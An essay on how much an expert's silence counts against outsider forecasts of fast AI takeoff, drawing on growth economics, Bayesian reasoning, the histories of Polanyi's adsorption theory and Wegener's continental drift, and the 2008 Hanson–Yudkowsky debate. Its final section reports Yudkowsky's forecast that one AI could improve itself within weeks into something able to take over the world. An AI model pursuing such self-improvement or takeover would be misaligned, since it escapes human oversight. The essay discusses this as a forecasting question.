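# Expert endorsement and outsider forecasts of AI takeoff

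## The forecasts in dispute, and what an expert's silence can show

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts days to months is called "fast" or "hard", and one that lasts years or decades is called "slow". The argument for a fast takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

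Since about 2008, much of the case for a fast takeoff has come from outsiders, meaning people without recognised standing in the field, however able they are. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist whose version of the idea is nicknamed "foom". For most of that time, recognised experts, whose positions, publications or prizes give them standing among their colleagues, did not endorse the argument. How much this counts against the argument, and whether anyone should expect experts to examine such arguments at all, depend on exactly what the outsiders forecast. They have made two claims, and one could be true without the other.

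### Takeoff and explosive growth

Good's loop has a threshold in it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work it out with the tools of growth economics. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency: the less computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given level, the higher the efficiency. A gain in efficiency changes how hard the next improvement is to find. It also yields more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Economists express each such link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. The strength of the whole loop is then

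(efficiency → new improvements) + (efficiency → AI capability) × (AI capability → new improvements)

where each bracket stands for one elasticity. If the sum is above 1, progress keeps speeding up with no extra researchers or chips. If it is below 1, progress fizzles out. So Good's "unquestionably" goes too far. AI could take over all of the research and the sum could still stay under 1, because ideas get harder to find or because experiments have to wait for chips. On a rough calibration, Cunningham and his co-authors reckon that the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9%, and rising.

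The term "intelligence explosion" also has more than one definition. Cunningham and his co-authors reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The philosopher Toby Ord has shown in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, as when an AI's ability A improves at the rate A × log(A). An expert could therefore consistently reject an "intelligence explosion" under one definition and accept it under another. Here the term has Good's looser sense, in which machines drive ever faster improvement by designing better machines.

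Explosive growth is a claim about the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as world output above 130% of its previous annual maximum, or growth of more than 30% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. Measuring from the previous maximum excludes a rebound after a crash. Explosive growth does not require machines smarter than people. One of their models produces it without any technological progress. If building an AI system that does the work of one average employee costs about $15,000, and the economy saves a fifth of its output, reinvestment multiplies the workforce fast enough to push growth past 30%. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also separates rapid growth from superhuman intelligence. He points out that no agent is smarter than a human in the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy that runs on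 emulated human brains and doubles within months.

A takeoff also doesn't guarantee explosive growth. AI might become superb at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result within minutes, but be much worse at the broader work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI research would then accelerate without economic output necessarily doing so.

### Who could judge

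AI researchers know what present systems can do and where they fail, but it is economists who have measured whether ten times as many researchers produce ten times as many ideas, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Growth economists, in turn, have to rely on others for the premise that AI can replace human labour. If that premise holds, standard growth models mostly predict explosive growth, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. But they warn that this applies the models beyond the range in which they have been tested, and they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

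A third group are forecasters, including the "superforecasters", who have a measured record of unusual accuracy on questions that have since been resolved. But in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts to calibrate against and draws on few disciplines. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The RAND team also cites a large survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The respondents may have had firm views about how slowly companies adopt machines, but it seems as likely that many were answering an economic question outside their field, since even within one definition the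 wording shifted the median by ten to fifteen years.

No single field covers the whole question, so people judge it in different ways. Those who take the outside view look at how similar claims have usually turned out. World growth has been roughly exponential for decades, AI has a long history of unkept promises, and most predictions of a total break with the past have failed. Those who take the inside view reason from the details of the case. Yudkowsky prefers the inside view, and illustrates the choice with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone extrapolating from this would have expected it to level off again. Fermi, who understood the physics, announced that the next pull would make the count climb without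 stopping, and it then doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence as Fermi understood neutrons. People who take the inside view without a tested theory can make mistakes that they cannot see.

Counting a lack of expert endorsement against a forecast is itself an outside view, because it judges the forecast as a member of the class of claims that specialists have not taken up, most of which are presumably wrong.

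### Four responses

What an expert does with an outsider's argument can take four forms, and disputes about takeoff have often blurred them.

Silence is the most common expert response, and it shows little about what the expert thinks. The expert may never have heard of the argument, may have heard of it but not read it, may have read it and found it poor, or may agree but prefer not to say so. There is some evidence for the last possibility. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the premise, but this is weak evidence about the profession, because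 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part and the interviewers had looked for researchers with published work close to the topic.

When an expert rejects a forecast without giving reasons, onlookers can't tell whether the expert read the argument for it. This matters for cases such as the panel of AI researchers that voiced scepticism in 2009. A rejection with reasons is far more useful because others can check it. One example is the objection to Good's "unquestionably", although it comes from economists who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. They identify the step that does not follow and replace it with a number that companies could measure.

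To endorse a claim is to say publicly that it is right or, much more weakly, that it is worth taking seriously. In September 2026 three winners of the Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, joined Chan and colleagues in writing that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants serious attention. They name four frictions that could prevent one: diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed. Their statement ends the experts' silence on the weaker claim, but they do not endorse a takeoff in days. The statement also leaves open how much weight the experts' earlier silence deserved.

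### How a layperson can choose

Deference means adopting a view because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks when a layperson can do that rationally. He describes a novice who faces two rival experts and cannot judge the subject directly. He lists five sources of evidence the novice might use and finds a difficulty with each.

The novice can listen to the arguments. Much of their content will be out of reach, but Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how the exchange goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the first probably knows more. Polish and speed can mislead the novice here. For takeoff, the more basic obstacle is that this test needs an exchange. If an expert never replies, the novice can't conclude that the expert lost the debate.

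How much weight agreement among other experts deserves depends on how they came to agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule, which the next part returns to.

Credentials are a special case of agreement, because a degree or a post certifies that its holder has mastered the methods and propositions that the certifiers consider basic. Credentials help distinguish a physician from a quack, but they are less useful when the claim at issue departs from what the certifiers believe, because such claims tend to come from people with weak credentials whether they are brilliant or silly claims.

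Goldman illustrates the effect of interests and biases with a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can often find out who funds whom. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder to detect, and it also undermines agreement among experts as evidence. Both sides of the takeoff dispute have reason to suspect such a bias. Sceptics told Field and colleagues that AI companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating, while others said that academic culture rewards criticism and makes the subject risky for funding. The 2026 endorsement raises the same question, because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write it.

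Goldman considers track records perhaps the best source of evidence about who is an expert. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which almost nobody can judge today but any ordinary person there could check on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some knowledge that the novice lacks, even if the novice never learns how it works. But novices can seldom get these records. A takeoff would also happen only once, so an observer has to judge forecasters on smaller predictions along the way and hope that skill at those carries over.

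Goldman's novice also hears from two experts. In the takeoff dispute, one party has often been an outsider and the other has said nothing, and Goldman's list does not cover that case.

### Silence by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, of which Good was an early champion, can quantify what an expert's silence shows about an argument. The odds that the argument is sound, given the silence, are the prior odds multiplied by the probability of silence if the argument is sound and divided by the probability of silence if it is not.

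Suppose that the argument starts with a 10% chance of being sound, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert who has read it endorses it with probability 50% if it is sound and 5% if it is not. An expert who has not read it never endorses it. These are round figures for illustration, and "silence" for now covers anything short of endorsement. If r is the share of experts who have read the argument, the ratio is

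(1 − 0.5r) / (1 − 0.05r)

When r is 5%, this fraction is 0.975 / 0.9975, or about 0.977, and one expert's silence lowers the 10% to about 9.8%. When r is 90%, the fraction is 0.55 / 0.955, or about 0.576, and the 10% falls to about 6.0%. For an endorsement, readership multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels out, so a single endorsement multiplies the odds by ten and raises the 10% to about 53%, whether r is 5% or 90%.

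One expert's silence is weak evidence, but there are many experts. If twenty of them are silent, and each silence is independent of the others given whether the argument is sound, the likelihood ratio for one silence is raised to the twentieth power.

| What the experts do | 5% have read it | 90% have read it |
|---|---|---|
| One is silent | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Twenty are silent, independently | 6.6% | about 0.0002% |
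| Twenty are silent, nineteen because the first is | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| One endorses | 53% | 53% |

Two in a million is far too extreme a probability to draw from twenty people's silence, because the calculation wrongly treats each silence as independent. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of an expert if that person is just as likely to follow the expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Even someone who follows the expert only 40% of the time adds no evidence, provided that the 40% doesn't depend on whether the expert is right. Likewise, when researchers ignore an argument because a respected colleague ignores it, their silence adds no evidence beyond the colleague's.

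Experts can hold similar opinions without directly copying one another. Those in one field read the same journals, had the same teachers and face the same penalty for voicing an eccentric opinion, and the interviewees of Field, Douglas and Krueger reported that colleagues at similar institutions tend to think alike. Suppose this penalty cuts endorsement rates to a fifth, so that readers endorse 10% of sound arguments and 1% of unsound ones. Then even if there is a 90% chance that an expert has read an argument, the expert's silence lowers the probability that it is sound only from 10% to about 9.3%.

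Uncertainty about readership also makes the experts' silences correlated. Suppose an onlooker thinks it equally likely that 5% or 90% of the field has read the argument, and then observes twenty silent experts. The result is about 4.7%, far above two in a million. If 90% of the field had read a sound argument, some of the twenty would almost certainly have spoken up. Their silence is therefore evidence against the argument's soundness, but also against wide readership, and the probability that only 5% have read it rises from 50% to about 72%.

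The weight of a dismissal without reasons also depends on how many experts have read the argument. Suppose readers publicly dismiss a sound argument 10% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, while non-readers dismiss it 20% of the time whether or not it is sound. One dismissal without reasons then lowers the probability that the argument is sound from 10% to about 9.4% if few experts have read it, and to about 3.1% if most have. If the dismissal gives reasons that show the critic has read the argument, the probability falls to about 2.7% in either case.

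This is why so much of the dispute depends on which experts have read the argument. Two people can agree on the prior and on how well experts tell sound arguments from unsound ones, yet disagree about what the field's silence means, because one assumes that specialists studied the argument and were unimpressed, while the other assumes they never looked at it. A survey does not settle this. Each economist who responded to the 2025 and 2026 polls gave an answer, but could have done so without studying the argument.

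A sceptic can reply, with some force, that experts choose what to read and that the choice may itself be a judgement. If sound arguments eventually reach 60% of a field and unsound ones only 5%, then silence from one expert, who may or may not have read the argument, lowers the 10% to about 7.2%, and an argument still obscure after many years looks worse than the first calculation suggests. This reasoning holds only if experts choose what to read in a way that tracks quality. Specialists who skip everything without a university address or a journal's name will miss good outsiders as reliably as bad ones, so their neglect carries no information about the argument.

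## Two rejected theories that were right: Polanyi's adsorption and Wegener's continental drift

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist who later became a philosopher, thought that scientists were right to ignore most unorthodox claims, although some would turn out to be true. He knew this risk firsthand, because leading scientists had dismissed his theory of adsorption, which proved largely correct. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener fared worse, dying in 1930, about three decades before most geologists accepted his claim that continents move.

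### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

When a gas meets a solid surface, some of its molecules stick. Chemists call this adsorption. In 1914 Polanyi, who had just qualified as a doctor in Budapest, proposed that the surface attracts gas molecules from some distance away, however many others have already settled there. The gas condenses under this pull and can form a film several molecules thick. From 1916 the American chemist Irving Langmuir developed a rival theory, in which the film is only one molecule thick and molecules arrive and leave at rates that balance. Langmuir could therefore give a formula for the share of the surface that is covered:

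θ = αP / (1 + αP)

Here P is the pressure of the gas and α is a constant found by experiment. At low pressure the coverage rises in proportion to P, and at high pressure it levels off at 1, when the single layer is full. Polanyi had no such formula and could not say what the attractive force in his theory was.

In 1921 Polanyi presented the theory in Berlin at the institute of Fritz Haber, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Haber had made a point of inviting Albert Einstein, and *Polányi kontra Einstein*, by the historian Gábor Palló, describes how both men rejected the theory. They held that only electrical forces could act between molecules. Such forces seemed too weak to hold several layers, and the first layer would screen the surface from any molecules beyond it. Polanyi was thirty and new to both Berlin and physical chemistry, and he later wrote that he had barely survived the occasion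 professionally.

Neither Einstein nor Haber did research on adsorption. Others in the room did, and one of them, Hermann Mark, recalled that they were quite satisfied with Polanyi's account, which fitted the classical thermodynamics they used every day. An observer that afternoon would have come closer to the right answer by asking these specialists than by trusting the more eminent Einstein and Haber, who were wrong.

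In 1930 Fritz London, a physicist who attended seminars at Haber's institute, found the missing force. He calculated from quantum mechanics that even neutral atoms attract one another weakly. Other molecules do not screen this attraction, and it reaches far enough to hold more than one layer. London and Polanyi used it to explain adsorption in a paper published that year, and Polanyi felt he had won a fifteen-year war. In his 1932 Nobel lecture, Langmuir argued against thick films without mentioning Polanyi.

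Polanyi told a friend that his own theory was perfectly true and Langmuir's was wrong, but chemists eventually kept both. Palló explains that Polanyi's theory suits the weaker kind of adsorption, with binding energies below about 10 kilocalories per mole, and Langmuir's suits the stronger, chemical kind.

### Polanyi's defence of the people who dismissed him

Polanyi told this story in *Science* in 1963, and he did not think his colleagues could have avoided the mistake. In the passage that Jones reprints in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi insists that science needs an orthodoxy, that this orthodoxy can permit only limited dissent, and that dissenters run grave risks. He wanted scientists to admit that this balance between orthodoxy and dissent existed, but he did not ask them to change it. He also objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that science had triumphed by replacing authority with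 observation and inference.

Polanyi's reasons were mostly practical. Polanyi (1962) had argued in *The Republic of Science* that journals receive so many papers from cranks, frauds and bunglers that editors must often refuse a paper merely because its conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, so each relies on colleagues in overlapping fields for the rest. Scientists also have to be suspicious of their own odd results. In a line quoted by the historian Mary Jo Nye in *Michael Polanyi (1891-1976)*, Polanyi wrote that if he had taken every anomaly in his laboratory at face value, research "would instantly degenerate into a wild-goose chase after imaginary fundamental novelties".

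Polanyi had a good example in a 1947 report by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi later worked out a possible explanation for the result and concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

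In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent made this defence more precise. According to the description of a volume of responses edited by Ernest Hook, Stent called a claim "premature" if no simple series of logical steps connects it to accepted knowledge, and thought scientists could properly ignore such claims to avoid pursuing too many false leads. Polanyi's claim that adsorbed films were thick was premature in this sense until London described a force that could account for them.

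Polanyi's argument against examining every unorthodox claim is strong if examining means repeating the experiments, but much weaker if it only means having somebody read the paper. Suppose that one unorthodox claim in a thousand is sound. Reading a thousand papers at two hours each takes about one working year, while repeating a thousand experiments at three months each takes 250 years. These figures are invented, but the gap would still be large if they were changed considerably. Reading may not be enough, however, since Einstein and Haber listened to Polanyi's theory and still wrongly rejected it.

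Polanyi's own case is a poor example of neglect. Two of the most eminent scientists in Germany heard him out and gave him reasons for rejecting his theory, and he spent the next decade trying to answer them. Their objections were sensible by the physics of 1921. A rule requiring scientists to examine every deviant claim would not have helped him, because they had examined his.

The rejection did more than delay the theory's acceptance. By the time Polanyi had his answer, most chemists had lost interest in the question. Paul Craig Roberts, who knew Polanyi in his later years, had the impression that Manchester never let him teach the theory when he was a professor there. Luck also played a large part in the correction. Haber had hired Polanyi in 1923 for his work on crystals, so Polanyi was at the institute when London came to its seminars. A dissenter with no second line of research might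 well have left science by then.

Polanyi's rule also depends on some people breaking it. We know that physicists missed nothing in Rayleigh's experiment because Polanyi, unlike them, looked for an explanation. He wrote that professional standards must encourage rebellion as well as discipline. But rebels bear most of the losses when they fail and share the benefits with everyone when they succeed, so there will probably be too few of them. Polanyi himself became one by accident, and admitted that he would never have conceived his theory if he had known the physics of the day better.

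### How geologists received continental drift

Wegener was also new to geology. He had been reading seriously in the field for about four months when he first presented his theory, to a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt in January 1912. He had noticed how well the coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and had then learned that the two continents share many fossils. Geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean, which Wegener thought was physically impossible. Scientific American's *January 6 1912 Continental Drift* translates a passage in which he reasoned that a continent cannot sink because it is lighter than the material on which it rests. If the continents had once been joined and no bridge could have sunk, they must have moved apart.

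Besides the fossils, the theory could explain the traces of ice sheets about 300 million years old that geologists had found in South America, South Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had been in their present places, the ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached into the tropics. On Wegener's map, the glaciated regions lay together around the South Pole.

The main dispute began after 1922, when translations of Wegener's book appeared. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes the British geologist Philip Lake, who wrote of Wegener that "he is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Others diagnosed him with "moving crust disease", according to Discover's *Continental Drift*. An American geologist, Rollin Chamberlin, reported the complaint that believing Wegener meant forgetting seventy years of learning.

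Some of the criticism was fair. Wegener thought Greenland had separated from Europe so recently that the two should still have been moving apart by about two metres a year, which is roughly a hundred times too fast. The forces he suggested, which came from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to push continents through solid rock.

He also had able supporters, including Reginald Daly at Harvard, Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa. An anonymous reviewer in *Nature* wrote in 1922 that the theory, if confirmed, might change thinking as much as Copernicus had. Geologists debated Wegener's theory, though many may not have read his book closely. The historian Mott Greene found that neither opponents nor supporters seemed to understand the theory clearly, and suspected that most scientists waited until someone they trusted or feared took a side.

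### Was the missing mechanism to blame?

In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes rejects the usual explanation that geologists dismissed the theory because nobody knew what could move a continent. Geologists debated several mechanisms in the 1920s. Daly proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melts the rock beneath them and frees them to move. Holmes suggested that the same heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust, and that these currents carry the continents along. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, and his account is close to the modern one, but American opposition continued.

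Oreskes traces that opposition to three commitments. American geologists prized the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which a scientist gathers observations and weighs several explanations against one another. Wegener seemed to have started from one grand idea and collected evidence for it. Both sides accepted isostasy, the principle that mountains float, but American geologists were attached to a particular version of it. In their version, all blocks of crust reach the same depth and the high ones are made of lighter rock. In the other, the high ones are thicker. American surveyors had used the first version to predict gravity across the United States very precisely. Moving continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, which contradicted the first version.

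The third commitment was to using the present as a guide to the past. Geologists inferred ancient climates from fossils, assuming that tropical latitudes have tropical animals. If the arrangement of the continents could change the climate at a given latitude, that inference was unreliable. In a lecture reported in The Daily Princetonian's *Oreskes discusses trust in scientific findings* (2016), Oreskes called such excessive commitment to method "methodological fetishism".

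Oreskes also rejects the idea that Wegener came too early. In *Plate tectonics* (2011), she quotes Daly complaining in 1921 of the "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". The old theory, that mountains are wrinkles on a cooling and shrinking Earth, had collapsed after physicists found that radioactivity heats the planet's interior.

Two comparisons support Oreskes's argument that the lack of a proven mechanism was not decisive in 1926. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), she finds that Europeans were more receptive to the theory than Americans, though neither had a proven mechanism. And when geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents move, they still had not agreed on what forces moved them.

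Weber and Šešelja (2020) challenge her account in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*, arguing that research-related reasons can explain the main turns of the debate, even if some participants were biased. Holmes's mechanism was tentative and had little evidence, so geologists had good grounds for not accepting drift. This seems a good reason not to accept drift, but it doesn't explain why Americans accepted the alternative so easily. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had repeatedly risen to connect the continents and then sunk. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. The idea won wide acceptance, and du Toit's comprehensive 1937 survey of the evidence for drift had little effect in North America.

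### The evidence that changed minds

British physicists reopened the question in the 1950s while studying the Earth's magnetic field. Some rocks preserve the direction of the field at the time they form. In old rocks this direction did not match the present one, so either the magnetic poles had moved or the continents had. If only the poles had moved, rocks everywhere would have recorded the same track, but by the late 1950s measurements from India and Australia pointed to moving continents.

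The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents. He proposed that new sea floor forms along mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards and sinks again at deep trenches. Geophysicists had meanwhile shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, reasoned that if both ideas were true, the sea floor would have parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. Rock forming at a ridge would record the field's direction at the time and then move away on both sides. Two journals rejected Morley's paper in 1963, the same year *Nature* published Vine and Matthews.

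By 1966 surveys of the sea floor had confirmed the stripes. This was far better evidence than matching coastlines, because the theory had predicted a detailed pattern that nobody had designed it to explain. Within two years geophysicists had described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates, and by the early 1970s plate tectonics had unified the earth sciences. In plate tectonics, continents ride on plates that include the sea floor, whereas Wegener thought they ploughed through it.

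The decisive evidence for continental drift came from research done for other reasons, not from experts re-examining Wegener's book. The British groups wanted to understand magnetism, and the US Navy had paid for much of the sea-floor research for military reasons. London, likewise, had not set out to rescue Polanyi's adsorption theory. Both cases favour Polanyi's view that an orthodox science can correct itself through its ordinary work. But Hess was reviving an idea that Holmes had published decades before, and a measurement is much easier to interpret when someone has kept the right hypothesis alive.

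### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a table-top cell. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, using an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Most physicists thought fusion in such a cell was impossible, because deuterium nuclei repel one another far too strongly to fuse at the cell's temperature.

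Laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment within days, although by Polanyi's rule physicists should have ignored the claim, as they had ignored Rayleigh's. Some reported successes that did not last. The Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within the week after finding that its detector responded to heat. Careful attempts at the California Institute of Technology, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the British laboratory at Harwell found no fusion. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. Decades later, a team funded by Google looked again and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect either.

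The sceptics had a clear test based on known physics. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron, so each watt of fusion power should produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That many neutrons would have endangered anyone standing beside the cell, but Fleischmann and Pons were in good health.

Fleischmann and Pons's claim of cold fusion got attention because it offered cheap energy, the apparatus looked simple, and both men had established reputations in chemistry. Of these, only their reputations might have made fusion in the cell more plausible to a physicist. Wegener's theory could not be tested as quickly. He suggested measuring the distance between continents, but they move only a few centimetres a year, and the instruments of the 1920s would have needed far longer than a decade to detect any movement.

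Cold fusion suggests that science can examine an unorthodox claim without serious harm. Many laboratories lost some months, and physics went on as before. This does not show that they could do so often, and the great majority of unorthodox claims are not easy to test and would bring much smaller benefits if true.

### Why vindicated outsiders make a poor sample

People who want experts to take an outsider seriously often cite Wegener or Galileo. These examples prove that experts can be wrong, but they are almost no help in estimating how often a rejected claim is right, because writers choose cases in which the outsider was right.

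Suppose scientists reject 10,000 claims, of which ten are sound. Historians later celebrate nine of those ten, while only one in a thousand of the unsound claims becomes famous as a folly. Someone who looks only at the famous cases will find nine vindicated claims and about ten follies, and may conclude that a rejected claim has nearly an even chance of being right, when the true chance is one in a thousand. Estimating the real rate requires a list made before the outcomes were known, such as all the papers a journal rejected in a given year.

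Another reason Galileo is a poor example is that he was a professor of mathematics when he turned his telescope on the sky in 1609, and Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed his main observations within about two years. His later trial was a case of a church forbidding a conclusion, which is a different problem from specialists declining to read an amateur.

Selection also hides errors of the opposite kind. If experts dismiss a sound idea and its author gives up, it may never appear on anyone's list. This nearly happened to another of Polanyi's ideas, his 1921 proposal that cellulose consists of very long chain molecules. Berlin's chemists objected, and he and his colleagues dropped the idea, which Nye notes was correct. We know about the mistake today because Hermann Staudinger was developing the theory of such molecules in Zurich. Nobody knows how many other sound ideas were dropped when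 no one else was developing them.

Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* reports that Oreskes criticizes the "mythology" of the lone genius, which opponents of climate science have used to dismiss expert agreement. In *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, her reply to the philosopher Miriam Solomon, she faults Solomon for praising dissent without considering how people have used it as a political tool, for instance against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

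### A hearing without acceptance

Sociologists and philosophers have also argued for stricter norms for experts than Polanyi's. The best known come from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who set out the norms of science in the 1940s. Under "universalism", scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, standing or character of the person who makes it. Under "organised scepticism", they suspend judgement until they have the evidence and exempt no belief from scrutiny. Neither norm requires anyone to read everything. But organised scepticism applies to comfortable ideas as well as disturbing ones, and the geologists who demanded so much of Wegener accepted the sinking isthmuses without the same scrutiny.

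In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that a community's agreement counts as knowledge only if the community meets conditions that include recognised places for criticism, shared standards, and an equality of intellectual authority that allows for differences in expertise. The most demanding condition is "uptake", which requires the community to respond to criticism and change its beliefs where the criticism warrants it. This requirement also applies to critics, so someone who repeats an objection after others have answered it has no claim to further replies. The Berlin seminar did fairly well by this standard, since Einstein and Haber gave Polanyi objections that he could try to meet, but American geology after 1937 did badly.

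Polanyi would reply that such a standard, applied to everyone, would bring research to a halt. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which removes much of the conflict. *Scientific Promise* (2026) explains that accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it. Whether to accept a theory depends on how well supported it is, but whether to pursue it depends on what scientists might learn by working on it, so they can sensibly pursue a theory they think is probably false.

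Judging a theory worth pursuing requires a different standard from accepting it, not just a lower one. If the standard were only lower, *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out, scientists would always pursue the best-established theories, which would defeat the purpose. Laudan held that a theory with serious conceptual or empirical problems can still be worth pursuing if it might solve problems that its rivals cannot. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) describes the judgement as a rough first selection of stimulating ideas, to which the strict rules for acceptance do not apply, although some early success with the evidence can count in an idea's favour.

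By these criteria, Weber and Šešelja conclude that Wegener's theory was worth pursuing in the 1920s, despite the objections to accepting it. Few scientists seem to have agreed. According to Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, as late as the middle of the century only a few thought drift worth attention even as a working hypothesis.

Polanyi doesn't separate deciding what to accept from deciding what to investigate. He defends journals that refuse implausible papers and laboratories that would not let a student start on an implausible problem. The first policy protects what scientists accept, but the second also prevents anyone from finding out whether they were wrong. A field gives up little by relaxing the second policy, since only a few people need to pursue an implausible idea. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution in Washington,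 at Daly's urging, paid for du Toit to travel to South America and compare its rocks with those he knew in South Africa. No American geologist had to believe in drift for him to make the trip, and he found the matches that Wegener's theory required.

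## Hanson and Yudkowsky on a panel of sceptical AI researchers, 2009–2010

A panel of leading AI researchers discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion for several months and came out sceptical, but published little argument for its view. In November 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked Eliezer Yudkowsky to account for the panel's scepticism. The two had already spent several weeks arguing about takeoff, but could not agree on which kinds of reasoning to trust.

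### The 2008 debate

Hanson teaches at George Mason University. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, credits him with a leading part in the first prediction markets inside a company, in 1990. In a prediction market, people bet on the answer to a question, and the price reflects their combined beliefs. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, worked for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. In 2008 the two men debated each other on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where both wrote. Their posts from that debate, with some later material, fill more than 700 pages of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

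Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself, within weeks, from something nobody had noticed into something able to take over the world. His precedents were the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the first molecule that copied itself. Hanson also thought machine intelligence could speed up growth until the economy doubled every month, but he expected many competitors to share in that growth. He doubted that one team could get far ahead, because tools get better through thousands of small insights from everyone who builds and uses them, and rivals copy one another.

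Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method in "What Core Argument?", near the end of the debate. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that their usefulness should be tested on familiar cases, where people know enough to catch mistakes. He said that no field had tested Yudkowsky's abstractions this way, and that Yudkowsky predicted growth far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would expect.

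Hanson had already complained about unvetted abstractions earlier in the debate, and Yudkowsky had replied then that Hanson's own models were no better tested. For comparison he pointed to a simple model of his own. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the engineers themselves become software running on those computers. Let s be the speed of the computers relative to the start. Human engineers give ds/dt = s/T, where T is about 26 months, the time in which speed grows by a factor of e. Engineers who think s times faster give

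ds/dt = s²/T, so that s = T / (T − t)

and the speed becomes infinite after 26 months. Yudkowsky did not expect infinity, only that the runaway would last for as long as the ordinary doublings would have lasted. He thought this went no further beyond experience than Hanson's economy with its monthly doublings, and that most economists would refuse to believe either.

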